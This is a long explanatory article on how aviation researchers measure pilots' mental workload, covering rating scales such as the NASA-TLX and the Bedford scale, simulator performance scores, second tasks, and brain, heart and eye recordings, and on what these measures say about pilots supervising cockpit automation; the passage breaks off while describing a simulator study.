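# Measuring pilots' mental workload, and what it says about human oversight of automation

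## What mental workload is and why aviation measures it

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Aviation psychologists measure it in simulators and in flight, using questionnaires, performance tests, and recordings of brain, heart and eye activity. They worry about pilots with no spare capacity, who will eventually neglect a task, and about pilots with almost nothing to do, who may stop paying attention. Now that automation does most of the flying in cruise, it also matters whether a pilot monitoring it could still notice a failure and step in.

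The concept of mental workload comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a review of workload measurement in human-computer interaction, dates the concept to the 1970s and 1980s, when the early concern was the load on pilots of automated aircraft. (The NASA-TLX, or NASA Task Load Index, is a questionnaire that rates workload on six scales.) A common definition, from O'Donnell and Eggemeier (1986), is that workload is the part of a person's mental resources that a task needs. Hamann and Carstengerdes (2026) still start from this definition in *Windows into the mind*, which describes their attempts to measure pilots' workload from brain recordings.

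The definition rests on a theory of attention. In 1973 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described attention as a single limited supply that a person can divide among tasks; performance fails when the tasks together need more than the supply. Christopher Wickens later replaced the single supply with several, so that two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same one. A driver follows spoken directions more easily than written ones because reading competes with watching the road. By the same reasoning, a pilot looking for the runway should take in a spoken height call more easily than a written one. If Wickens is right, a single figure for workload leaves out useful information about which supply is used up.

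### One approach, two pilots

Suppose a novice and an experienced captain fly the same approach in the same aircraft and weather. The task demand, meaning what the task requires regardless of who performs it, is identical. Both pilots must hold the descent path and speed, extend the flaps and landing gear on time, run the checklist and answer the controller. The captain does much of this from habit and has attention left for the aircraft ahead. The novice has to think about each step, so the same demand takes up far more of the novice's capacity. Both may still land equally well, in which case the difference in their workload will show only if something extra happens, such as a late change of runway.

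Effort is a separate concept. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* (Alsanousi and Prabhu, 2026) uses "effort" to mean the resources a person actually mobilises, and notes that a disengaged person may put little into a very demanding task. For example, a novice who gives up on a checklist reduces their effort without changing the task's demand.

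Lifting a weight makes a fair comparison. The force needed is a fixed quantity, but how hard the lift feels depends on fitness and training, as de Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014), in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, observe. They add that mental workload has no standard unit of its own. The nearest thing to arithmetic is a definition by Wickens, which uses time:

workload = time required ÷ time available

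If a pilot has 50 seconds for a checklist and a radio call, a captain who needs 30 seconds has a ratio of time needed to time available of 0.6. A novice who needs 60 seconds has a ratio of 1.2, and will do something late or not at all. The ratio doesn't account for how hard the thinking is or whether tasks can overlap, so it is a rough guide at best.

A review by Longo and colleagues, cited by Babaei and colleagues, counted 68 definitions of mental workload. Some define it by the task, some by the person's effort and a few by the resulting performance, while the most cited definitions combine all three. Many researchers also use "cognitive load" or "cognitive workload" to mean much the same thing. A manufacturer who simplifies a display lowers the task demand for everybody, whereas an instructor who drills a trainee lowers that trainee's workload without changing the demand. Anyone who uses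 one word for both demand and workload will struggle to say which one they have measured.

### Overload, underload and the middle

Pilots are overloaded when a task demands more mental capacity than they have available, and underloaded when it demands so little that their attention drifts. Hamann and Carstengerdes report that people in aviation generally believe a medium workload is ideal, because pilots with too little to do disengage and pilots with too much to do make errors.

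The idea of limited capacity explains more or less directly why performance suffers when workload is too high. It doesn't explain why performance would suffer when workload is too low, since spare capacity ought to be harmless, so that claim needs its own evidence that idle attention wanders. Hebbar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021), in *Correlation Between Physiological and Performance-Based Metrics to Estimate Pilots' Cognitive Workload*, cite a 1908 paper by Yerkes and Dodson for the claim that low workload brings boredom and worse performance. That paper studied how the strength of a stimulus affects the speed at which mice form a habit. It became the usual source for an upside-down U, in which performance rises with stress up to a point and then falls. According to Masi, Amprimo and colleagues (2023), in *Stress and Workload Assessment in Aviation*, researchers no longer accept the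 curve as an accurate model even for stress, because too many other factors affect the result.

Stress is not workload, so this does not refute the claim about pilots, but it does remove one of the usual arguments for it. There are more direct reasons to doubt the claim. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) notes that workload can change on very easy or very hard tasks while performance stays the same, and that both can rise together on absorbing tasks, such as those resembling video games. Workload also has no unit, so nobody can say where the middle lies except for a particular person doing a particular job. Keeping pilots away from both extremes is sensible advice, but there is much less support for the idea of a best level in between that a designer could aim for.

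### From flying to supervising

Underload became a serious concern once automation took over much of the handling. Hamann and Carstengerdes describe how crews have become smaller as automation has increased, and pilots now make few manual inputs in cruise. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* takes this shift as a starting point. The workload problem it describes has changed from having too much to do and keep track of to having to oversee functions that the aircraft performs by itself. Overseeing them requires situation awareness, which means noticing what matters, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The paper's central thesis is that this awareness requires attention and reasoning, and is therefore part of the crew's mental workload. A pilot who makes few manual inputs may therefore still be working hard.

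*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mainly about process plants with examples from the flight deck, explains why supervising automation is harder than it looks. Designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate as much as they can, and the operator is left with the tasks they couldn't automate. In practice, these are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

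The skills an operator needs to take over from automation fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years only monitoring may perform like a beginner again. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but clumsy control adds to their workload.

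Taking over from automation also requires knowing what is going on. Someone who controls a process by hand keeps a running set of predictions and decisions about it in mind, which Bainbridge called working storage. This takes time to build, so operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act at once has only minimal information to go on. In aviation, this is called being out of the loop, which means having lost track of what the automation is doing and so being slow or unable to take over.

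Bainbridge cited experiments by Mackworth to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. A person also cannot check, in real time, a computer that decides faster and weighs more factors, and can at most judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

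This argument relied on other people's studies, which had mixed results. Ephrath and Young had found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. In another study of Ephrath's, computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. So automation may lower workload or raise it, depending on what else the person has to do. Bainbridge's straightforward remedy for a plant that can stop at little cost was automatic shutdown, but an aircraft in flight does not have that option.

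The term "human-in-the-loop" can describe a simulation or an automated system. In a human-in-the-loop simulation, a real person rather than a computer model operates the simulated system, as when airline pilots fly a simulator to try out a new display. An automated system is human-in-the-loop if a person takes part in its decisions or control. A pilot who has to approve each change of route is in the loop in that formal sense, but can still be "out of the loop" if they approve changes without a clear idea of what the automation is doing.

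### What the measurements are for

Aviation measures workload mainly to evaluate cockpits, decide how many pilots they need, and assess trainees. Manufacturers and regulators need to know whether a cockpit and its crew size suit the work. Hebbar and colleagues list the evaluation of cockpit displays as one application, and proposals to leave one pilot alone at the controls in cruise depend on whether that pilot has the capacity for it. In training, instructors want to know whether a trainee who flies well has capacity to spare or is at the limit, which flying scores alone don't show.

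Workload readings are much harder to interpret when the question is whether someone supervising an automated system could still intervene. A low reading is equally consistent with a calm expert who is following everything and a pilot who stopped following ten minutes ago, because a problem the pilot hasn't noticed doesn't add to the pilot's workload.

### The dispute over the concept

All of this assumes that workload can be measured, which some researchers in the field doubt. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) criticized explaining what people do by everyday notions about their state of mind. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of people to become less vigilant when automation works well. They objected that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove them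 false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

The worry is that explanations based on workload can be circular. An investigator might say that a crew flew through its assigned altitude because their workload was too high, then cite the missed altitude as evidence of the high workload. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to put less weight on inferred states of mind and to study the characteristics of performance.

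Twenty years later, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) broadened their criticism in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*. They complain that the field treats people as machine parts and their variability as a defect, even though people's ability to adapt fills the gap between how designers imagine the work and how it really goes. Measuring how much of a pilot's capacity is in use fits awkwardly with that view, because it leaves out what the pilot might improvise.

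In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation against the earlier criticism. They pointed to a large body of experiments and noted that researchers can study these concepts through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, with the help of computer models. They insisted that workload is distinct from performance, as the example of the novice and the captain illustrates. On falsifiability, they replied that it makes sense to ask whether a concept helps to predict anything, but not whether it is false, because a concept is not a statement of fact.

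That is a good answer to the charge of circularity if measurements taken independently of the error agree with one another, but often they don't. Matthews and colleagues describe a study in which people's ratings and the readings from five physiological sensors were largely unrelated. In four simulation studies, on work such as controlling a nuclear plant or operating uncrewed vehicles, harder conditions always raised the ratings, but the accompanying bodily changes differed between kinds of work. They also compared NASA-TLX ratings with ten performance scores from demanding tasks, in groups of 101 to 342 people. Higher overall workload ratings went with worse performance on only four of the ten. The measures may agree better when researchers follow the same person across conditions, though Matthews and colleagues do not think this is enough to support the idea that a single quantity lies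 behind them all.

They do not recommend giving up on measurement either. Workload ratings have helped to detect dangerous levels of demand, compare interfaces, and predict whether an operator can take on extra tasks. One option they offer is to treat each measure as a predictor and judge it by what it predicts, whatever it may or may not reveal about the mind. This seems the safer course for aviation, but it requires validating every measure separately for each use. A questionnaire score that predicts missed radio calls in a simulator is good evidence about missed radio calls, but its success does not validate a heart-rate figure from the same flight, even if both are called workload.

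## Rating scales, flying performance and second tasks

To test whether a measure responds to workload, researchers change the task demand in a simulator and see whether the measure changes with it. This way, they know in advance when workload should be high. Some measures need no sensors on the body. Pilots can rate their own workload, and experimenters can score how well the pilots fly or handle a second task while flying.

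### How a simulator trial varies workload

The experimenter designs several versions of a flight that differ in difficulty. An easy version might be a straight approach in clear weather, while a hard one adds a crosswind, a failed instrument and more radio calls. Each pilot usually flies every version, so the experimenter can compare each pilot's hard and easy flights.

Pilots who fly several versions of a flight improve with practice and eventually tire. If everyone flies the easy version first, nobody can tell whether a change in scores on the later flight came from its difficulty, from practice or from tiredness. Researchers usually let pilots practise before the scored flights and then mix the order, either at random or by giving each order to equal numbers of pilots. Practice and tiredness still affect the scores, but they affect easy and hard flights about equally.

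Mixing the order is not always practical. In *Real-Time Neurophysiological and Subjective Indices of Cognitive Engagement in High-Speed Flight*, D'Alessandro, Mackie and colleagues (2024) had six experienced US Army helicopter pilots fly scouting missions in a NASA simulator. Each pilot flew two of four simulated aircraft, always starting with the one whose computer had full authority over the flight controls. This gave pilots time to train on each aircraft, but any difference between a pilot's two aircraft could also be due to the order in which they were flown.

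The experimenter also has to check that the levels differed in difficulty. Hebbar and colleagues did this with a memory test in which people pressed a key if a digit matched the one presented one, two or three places earlier. When the digits appeared on a screen, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 94.2% and then 89.1%. When people heard the digits in a dark room, accuracy was 96.1%, 96.2% and 87.4%, so there was no sign from accuracy that the middle level was harder than the easy one. People may have worked harder to stay accurate, or the two levels may have been about equally demanding. If a workload measure failed to separate those levels, the experimenter would struggle to tell whether the measure was at fault.

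### MATB-II, a laboratory substitute for the flight simulator

Realistic flight simulators are expensive, and few laboratories have ready access to pilots. Many researchers therefore use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a set of computer tasks that NASA developed in the early 1990s to resemble the work of an aircrew. *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery II (MATB-II) Software for Human Performance* (Santiago-Espada, Myer and colleagues, 2011) describes the version now in general use, which runs on an ordinary Windows computer. People with no flying experience can take part after some training.

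The participant has four tasks on one screen:

- **Monitoring:** press a key when a warning light or one of four moving scales leaves its normal state.
- **Tracking:** use a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window.
- **Communications:** retune a radio when a recorded message contains the participant's own call sign, and ignore all other messages.
- **Fuel management:** keep two tanks near 2,500 units by switching eight pumps on and off, some of which may fail.

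The software records reaction times, missed signals, false alarms and the size of tracking and fuel errors. Experimenters raise the demand by making events more frequent, letting them overlap or adding tasks. They can also automate a task, according to NASA's *Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB-II)* page. Automatic tracking is a simple stand-in for an autopilot.

This flexibility makes results hard to compare. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* (Pontiggia, Gomez-Merino and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 studies that used at least a low and a high level. The median was 3 events a minute for low workload and 23.5 for high, but the low settings went up to 17.2 and the high settings started at 9, so one study's low setting had more events a minute than another's high setting. Eleven of the studies randomised the order of the levels, four used a fixed order and four didn't report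 it. Only seven described their settings well enough for others to repeat the experiment.

In three of the studies, tracking was automatic at the low level of demand and manual at the high level, so the two levels differed in the kind of work as well as the amount. MATB-II is a cheap way to test whether a measure responds to demand at all. It is less useful for judging a cockpit, because the participants can't draw on the habits that let an experienced captain fly an approach with attention to spare.

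### NASA-TLX, step by step

Among the studies Masi and colleagues reviewed, most of those that had pilots rate their own workload used the NASA-TLX. Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed it in the 1980s, and NASA now describes it as the gold standard for measuring subjective workload. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, by Hart and Staveland, draws on ratings of ten possible workload factors from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation. An earlier NASA questionnaire had nine scales, which the developers found too many to use in a simulator. They also found that fatigue had little to do with workload and that stress overlapped with frustration.

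After a flight, the pilot gives six ratings from 0 to 100 by marking lines divided into 20 equal intervals. Mental, physical and temporal demand (time pressure) concern the task. Performance, effort and frustration concern how the pilot got on with it. The performance line runs from good to poor, so a high number means the pilot felt they did badly. NASA's manual for the first computer version warns that this has confused people.

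The pilot then sees the names of the six scales in all 15 possible pairs and picks from each pair the scale that contributed more to the workload of that task. A scale's weight is the number of times the pilot picked it, from 0 to 5, so the six weights add up to 15.

weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Suppose that a pilot gives these answers after a difficult approach:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
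|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Total | 320 | 15 | 1,000 |

The weighted score is 1,000 ÷ 15, or 66.7. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and average the six ratings, which gives a "raw" score of 320 ÷ 6, or 53.3.

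The weighted score is higher because this pilot gave the most weight to the scales with the highest ratings. Half of the gap comes from physical demand, which lowers the raw average but has no weight in the weighted score. The plain average of the other five ratings is 60. The other half of the gap comes from the extra weight on mental demand, time pressure and effort. A second pilot who gave the same six ratings but made the opposite choice in every pair would have a weighted score of only 40. The gap therefore reflects a pilot's opinion about which demands matter, and the weighted score can be above or below the raw average.

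NASA added the weights because people mean different things by workload. Some raters think mainly of time pressure, and others assume workload was low if they did well. The manual reports that weighted scores varied much less between people than a single rating of overall workload did. It also allows researchers to use one set of weights for several versions of a task, since collecting new weights for each version made the score only slightly more sensitive.

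Researchers still disagree about whether the weighting is worth the time. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) cites several studies in which raw and weighted scores correlated highly, which some researchers take as proof that the weights are redundant. But a high correlation only means that the two scores tend to rise and fall together. That is enough for comparing how demanding pilots find two cockpits, but the choice of score still matters if a manufacturer sets a limit of, say, 60, because the pilot in the example would be over the limit on one score and under it on the other.

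### The Bedford scale and ratings during flight

The Bedford scale is a simpler alternative that gives a single rating from 1 to 10. It derives from the Cooper–Harper scale, on which test pilots rate how hard an aircraft is to handle. The pilot works through a decision tree of up to three questions:

1. Was it possible to complete the task? If not, the rating is 10.
2. Was the workload tolerable? If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9.
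3. Was the workload satisfactory without reducing the task? If not, the rating is 4, 5 or 6. If so, it is 1, 2 or 3.

The pilot then chooses a rating within that group, mainly by how much spare capacity was left. A 3 means enough for all desirable additional tasks, a 6 means little, and a 9 means none, with serious doubt about keeping up the effort. Asking about spare capacity is sensible because a pilot would need it to deal with a sudden failure. However, pilots have to guess how they would have coped with extra work they weren't given.

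With Instantaneous Self-Assessment, the pilot rates workload from 1 (under-used) to 5 (overloaded) at regular intervals during the task, usually by pressing a button. D'Alessandro and colleagues adapted the Bedford scale for similar use by cutting it to five points and putting five buttons on the instrument panel. The buttons flashed every 30 seconds to prompt a rating, which produced about 20 ratings in a ten-minute mission.

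When the same pilots repeated a mission, their ratings agreed fairly well, with average reliability between 0.74 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Consistent ratings can still be wrong, though, because pilots who had learned to expect a hard stretch of canyon might rate it as hard every time.

### Interrupting the pilot or relying on memory

A full NASA-TLX takes 21 answers, so pilots normally complete it after landing, when it can't disturb the flight. They then have to rely on their memory of how the flight felt. Masi and colleagues consider the lack of a real-time reading its main limitation, since the effect of a brief event can be lost in the overall score. A pilot who had two terrible minutes in an otherwise quiet 40-minute flight might reasonably give either a high or a low rating.

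NASA's manual suggests playing back a video of the flight and pausing it after each segment so the pilot can rate it. In two simulations, one of flying a helicopter and one of supervising an automated system, ratings made during a replay correlated highly with those the same people made at the time. A Bedford rating is quick enough to collect after each phase of flight, so pilots have less to remember, but each rating still averages workload over the phase.

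Instantaneous ratings hardly depend on memory, but they interrupt the pilot repeatedly, including at the busiest moments. If a pilot ignores a prompt, the experimenter can't tell whether the pilot was overloaded or didn't notice it. On quiet flights, a light that flashes every 30 seconds gives a bored pilot something to do, so it may reduce the underload that the experimenter wants to measure.

Delayed ratings are sometimes more consistent than immediate ones. In *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance*, Yeh and Wickens (1984) collected ratings after each trial and again at the end of the session. The later ratings were generally more reliable, probably because people could compare all the tasks they had done. Yeh and Wickens recommend them for ranking systems against each other, though they do not argue that immediate ratings are less valid. A rating given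 at the end of a session cannot identify the moment at which a pilot became overloaded.

### Flying performance

An experimenter can avoid both problems by scoring the flying itself. The simulator records altitude, speed and heading throughout the flight, and the experimenter compares them with the values the pilot was supposed to hold. Experimenters often summarize the differences as a root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error.

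Suppose a pilot has to hold 5,000 feet and four readings show 5,030, 4,960, 5,000 and 5,050. The errors are +30, −40, 0 and +50 feet. Their average is only 10 feet, because errors above and below the target partly cancel out. The root mean square error is about 35 feet, which better describes how far the aircraft strayed.

Pilots may have to work hard to keep their errors small, so Hebbar and colleagues also looked at how people moved the controls. They used the duty cycle, the percentage of time the pilot is moving the controls, and "aggressiveness", how fast the control inputs change. A novice who holds altitude by correcting constantly might have the same altitude error as a captain but a much higher duty cycle.

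Researchers score flying performance mostly in simulators. Masi and colleagues found performance scores in 16 of the 35 simulator studies they reviewed and in none of the 13 studies of real flights. One of several obstacles in real flights is the need to keep flight data confidential.

When the autopilot is on, the experimenter can learn nothing about the pilot from these scores. The autopilot holds altitude, speed and heading equally well whether the pilot is checking the weather ahead, daydreaming or asleep, and the duty cycle is close to zero in all three cases. The experimenter can still score the pilot's own work, such as how quickly they notice a warning, whether they answer a radio call and whether they enter the right altitude. But these events are rare in a normal cruise, and adding enough of them to get a reliable score makes the cruise busier than normal.

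### Second tasks

A second task tests spare capacity more directly than asking pilots to estimate it. The experimenter might ask a pilot to press a button whenever a tone sounds. If flying takes up most of the pilot's capacity, the pilot will respond slowly or not at all.

The experimenter first measures the pilot's performance on the second task alone, then during an easy flight and a hard one. A pilot might respond in 0.4 seconds when doing nothing else, 0.5 seconds in cruise and 0.9 seconds on approach. The approach evidently leaves less capacity than the cruise, but the experimenter can't calculate what percentage is left, because nobody knows how reaction time translates into capacity.

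This reasoning holds only if pilots put flying first and give the second task whatever capacity is left. A pilot who lets the altitude drift to answer quickly will appear to have more spare capacity than they do. The second task also has to draw on the same kind of capacity as the flying. If Wickens is right that people have several separate supplies, a pilot struggling to keep up with visual information might still respond promptly to a tone. A visual second task would detect the problem better, but it would also interfere more with the flying.

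Yeh and Wickens's experiment shows how large the disturbance can be. Fifteen students used a joystick to keep a drifting cursor centred, and their average error was 0.152 when they did nothing else. Adding a simple memory task raised the error slightly, to 0.165. When each answer in the memory task required two key presses in the correct order, the error rose to 0.242, almost 60% more than for tracking alone. The students were told to treat both tasks as equally important, so the effect would probably be smaller for pilots who put flying first.

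In a real aircraft, a second task that disturbs the pilot's flying could be dangerous. One way to reduce the risk is to use a task that is already part of the pilot's job, such as answering radio calls. Pilots already know how to fit this around flying, but for the same reason they may do it well even when they have little capacity to spare.

### When ratings and performance part ways

Pilots who find a task harder often perform it worse, but not always. In *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload* (1988), Yeh and Wickens set out a theory of when performance and workload ratings diverge. They argued that performance depends on how many mental resources people devote to their tasks, how efficiently they use them and how much the tasks compete for the same ones. In their theory, ratings depend more on the total resources used and on the load on working memory, which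 holds information for immediate use. People who try harder may therefore perform better yet rate their workload higher.

In their 1984 experiments, students tracked a fast-moving cursor, sometimes with lines on the screen marking an acceptable range. The experimenters told them that the range stood for a safe altitude, and an unpleasant tone sounded whenever the cursor left it. With a narrow range, the average tracking error fell from 0.259 to 0.225, but rated workload rose from 1.72 to 2.49, on a scale where 1 was roughly the workload of a simple memory task.

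The students tracked better with the lines on the display but rated their workload higher, so an evaluator who had only one of these measures would choose a display based on which one it was. Some of the extra workload may have been annoyance at the tone, but the students also had a reason to try harder.

Ratings and performance also diverged in comparisons of two easy tasks with one hard task. For the same loss of performance, people rated the two easy tasks as more demanding, which Yeh and Wickens attributed to the work of coordinating them. But when two tasks competed for the same kind of capacity, performance fell more than one would expect from the ratings.

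The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others. Yeh and Wickens converted ratings and performance to common units in three different ways and tested each comparison with all three. The predicted divergence between two easy tasks and one hard one was statistically significant in 26 of 30 tests, the effect of extra effort in 7 of 9, and the effect of competition between tasks in only 15 of 36. They had also expected demands on perception and thinking to raise ratings more than demands on physical responses would, but only 2 of 12 tests supported this, and 5 showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The tests reused the same data, from groups of 14 or 15 students doing laboratory tasks, so they are a weak basis for estimating the size of the effects among airline pilots.

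Still, the results are a good reason not to choose a cockpit design by ratings alone. In another of the experiments, a symbol predicting where the cursor would go greatly improved tracking of a sluggish system, but the ratings understated the benefit. Yeh and Wickens warned that evaluators who relied on ratings might reject such displays.

More worryingly, a pilot who has stopped trying to keep up may report a comfortable workload. Yeh and Wickens cite a 1978 study by Tulga in which people who could no longer keep up lowered their standards, performed worse and felt less loaded. In their own results, however, the weaker trackers did worse with the narrow range than with a wide one but still rated the narrow range as more demanding, so giving up doesn't always make a task feel easier.

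## What brain, heart and eye recordings show

Recordings of the brain, heart and eyes continue throughout a flight and require nothing from the pilot. They don't depend on memory, and they still work when the autopilot is on and there is no manual flying to score. But none of them measures workload directly. A pilot's heart may speed up because of a difficult approach, a hot cockpit or an argument with the captain, and the recording can look much the same in each case.

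A good workload measure is sensitive, meaning it changes when workload changes, and specific, meaning it doesn't change when only other things do. Simulator trials mostly test sensitivity, because task demand is almost the only thing that varies in them. In a real cockpit, light, temperature and the amount of talking also vary, so a measure that did well in the simulator may be useless there.

### EEG and its two ratios

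Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software then calculates the strength, or power, of the voltage fluctuations in each frequency band. The bands that matter most here are theta (4–8 Hz, or cycles per second), alpha (8–12 Hz) and beta (about 13–30 Hz).

Theta power at the front of the head tends to rise when people hold more in working memory or control their attention more closely. Alpha power over the parietal area, towards the back of the head, tends to fall as that part of the brain becomes busier. Alsanousi and Prabhu cite a meta-analysis in which higher workload raised theta power by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.95). They describe the effect on alpha as weaker and more variable.

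Researchers often combine the bands into a single ratio. Two are common:

task load index = frontal theta ÷ parietal alpha

engagement index = beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Despite its name, the task load index is unrelated to the NASA-TLX questionnaire. The task load index and the engagement index are both supposed to rise when a task gets harder, but theta is in the numerator of the first and the denominator of the second. If theta and alpha power are both 10 units and beta is 6, a harder task that raises theta by 20% and changes nothing else would raise the task load index from 1.0 to 1.2 but lower the engagement index from 0.30 to 0.27. Beta would have to rise by 10% to keep the engagement index at 0.30.

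D'Alessandro and colleagues found that the engagement index rose and fell at similar points in the flight for all six of their helicopter pilots. On a mission through a narrow canyon, the index also correlated moderately with the pilots' own workload ratings (0.45 on average). On a mission along a river valley, the average correlation was −0.18, and 8 of the 12 individual correlations were negative. The researchers suggest that the river mission made demands that the index doesn't capture, or that the ratings and brain activity didn't line up in time. Alternatively, the mission may have loaded the pilots' memory, which would raise theta and so lower the index.

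Muscles and eyes also produce electrical signals, which can mask those from the brain. Luzzani, Buraioli and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Physiological Measures for Mental Workload Assessment in Aviation*, warn that blinks add a lot of power in the theta band, so a pilot who blinks more may appear to be thinking harder. D'Alessandro and colleagues asked their pilots to speak only when necessary to keep the recordings clean, which would be impractical for an airline crew. Their simulator also moved, and the plastic band that held the electrodes did not fit every head snugly. Software can remove much of this interference, but the usual method often needs an expert to pick out the unwanted parts by hand, and heavy cleaning can also remove some of the workload signal.

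### Blood oxygen in the brain

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) tracks blood oxygen in the outer layer of the brain. Small lamps on the head shine near-infrared light through the skull, and detectors a few centimetres away measure how much comes back. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs different wavelengths from oxygen-poor blood, so the device can estimate changes in each.

When part of the brain works harder, the body sends it more fresh blood than it needs. The level of oxygenated blood there should therefore rise, and the level of deoxygenated blood should fall. Most workload studies look for this change behind the forehead, in areas involved in working memory and decisions. The response takes several seconds to develop, so fNIRS, which measures this response, is slower than EEG, though it is less affected by electrical interference.

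The light passes through the scalp twice, and blood flow in the scalp changes for reasons unrelated to thinking. Researchers can place some detectors so close to the lamps that the light they pick up has passed only through the scalp, and then subtract that signal from the rest. Thick hair and head movements also interfere with the measurement.

Alsanousi and Prabhu report that activity at the front of the brain can decline when workload is very high, perhaps because people tire or give up. A low reading therefore doesn't prove that the task was easy.

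### Heart rate and its variability

An electrocardiogram uses electrodes on the chest to record a sharp electrical peak at each heartbeat. A cheaper optical sensor on a finger or wrist detects the pulse of blood, which reaches a finger about 0.2 seconds after the electrical peak. The basic data from both are the times between beats.

If four successive intervals between heartbeats are 800, 840, 780 and 860 milliseconds, their average is 820, or about 73 beats per minute. Heart rate variability is the variation around that average, so a heart that beat exactly every 820 milliseconds would have the same rate but no variability. One common measure, RMSSD, is the root mean square of the differences between neighbouring intervals. Here the differences are 40, −60 and 80, so RMSSD is about 62 milliseconds.

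Mental demand tends to weaken the nerve signals that slow the heart and adjust it from beat to beat, so heart rate should rise and its variability should fall. Researchers disagree about which is the better measure. Luzzani and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Wilson, who recorded ten pilots on real flights of about 90 minutes and found heart rate more sensitive than variability. A simulator study by Wei and colleagues found variability more sensitive. In a driving simulation with 892 people, cited by Alsanousi and Prabhu, both measures changed with workload, but average heart rate distinguished the workload levels better.

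Variability also takes time to measure. D'Alessandro and colleagues calculated it over a moving 60-second window, which would blur a ten-second crisis.

The heart responds to many things besides mental workload. The review *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices* gives an example in which heart rate rose because people were squatting, and warns that physical effort can also hide a real change in mental workload. Physical effort is less of a problem with airline pilots, who sit still for most of a flight. But emotion, heat and breathing also affect the heart, and a pilot's workload and anxiety are likely to rise at the same time.

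### Pupils, gaze and blinks

Eye trackers shine infrared light at the eyes and film the reflections. They can measure pupil size, where a person is looking and for how long, and how often the person blinks.

Pupils widen with mental effort. A meta-analysis of educational tasks, cited by Alsanousi and Prabhu, found a difference in pupil size of 0.72 standard deviations between hard and easy conditions. But pupils also respond strongly to light, and looking up from a dim display to a bright sky can change their size far more than a difficult calculation would. Sunlight can also disturb the eye tracker. Researchers had trouble with glare, shadows and calibration on US Air Force refuelling flights described by Luzzani and colleagues.

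How workload affects gaze depends heavily on the task. *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* (Tao, Tan and colleagues, 2019) reports that fixations, the pauses in which the eyes rest on one spot, got shorter as demand rose in simulated flying and driving. Alsanousi and Prabhu report longer fixations when people have to extract detail from one place. Both findings are plausible, because a pilot searching for traffic has to look around quickly, while a pilot studying a fuel page has to keep looking at it.

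Blink rate is also hard to interpret. Wilson's pilots blinked less during the more visually demanding parts of the flight, but some laboratory studies found more blinking under higher mental load, and blinking also increases with fatigue. A drop in blinking is probably better evidence of visual demand than of mental effort.

*Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (Sale, Stolar and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a task's layout can affect such measures. The researchers used an ordinary webcam to film 72 people working on an open-source version of NASA's task battery. When demand went from moderate to high, people's eyes moved faster, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and their eyelids narrowed slightly. People also looked down more, probably towards the keyboard, and opened their mouths more, which Sale and colleagues attribute to the extra radio messages.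 Such changes are evidence that more was happening in the task, but they don't measure how much of anyone's capacity it took up.

### Skin and breath

Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. A sensor passes a tiny current between two points on the hand or foot and measures the slow drift in conductance and the brief jumps that follow a surprise or a sudden demand. Both should increase with workload, but they also increase with emotion, exertion and heat. Wilson attached the sensors to pilots' feet and also recorded activity in a calf muscle to check whether working the pedals had caused the changes, which it apparently had not.

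A chest strap can record breathing. In most studies, researchers expect people to breathe faster as workload rises, but Luzzani and colleagues list breathing rate as falling. Speech also disrupts breathing, so a busy radio frequency could change the reading even if the pilot found the calls easy.

### Eight recording methods in one cockpit

Workload measures are hard to compare across studies because the tasks and people differ. A trial at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) avoided this problem by recording many measures at once. Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues fitted airline pilots with EEG, fNIRS, an electrocardiogram, eye-tracking glasses, and sensors for blood pressure, breathing, skin conductance and skin temperature (*Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*, July 2026).

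The researchers recruited 16 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 and excluded two who arrived too sleepy. The remaining 14, all men, had between 950 and 17,500 hours of flying experience. Each flew alone in a simulated cruise of about 60 minutes, in good weather and with the autopilot handling most functions. The pilots had to correct the altitude whenever it strayed more than 40 feet from 20,000 feet.

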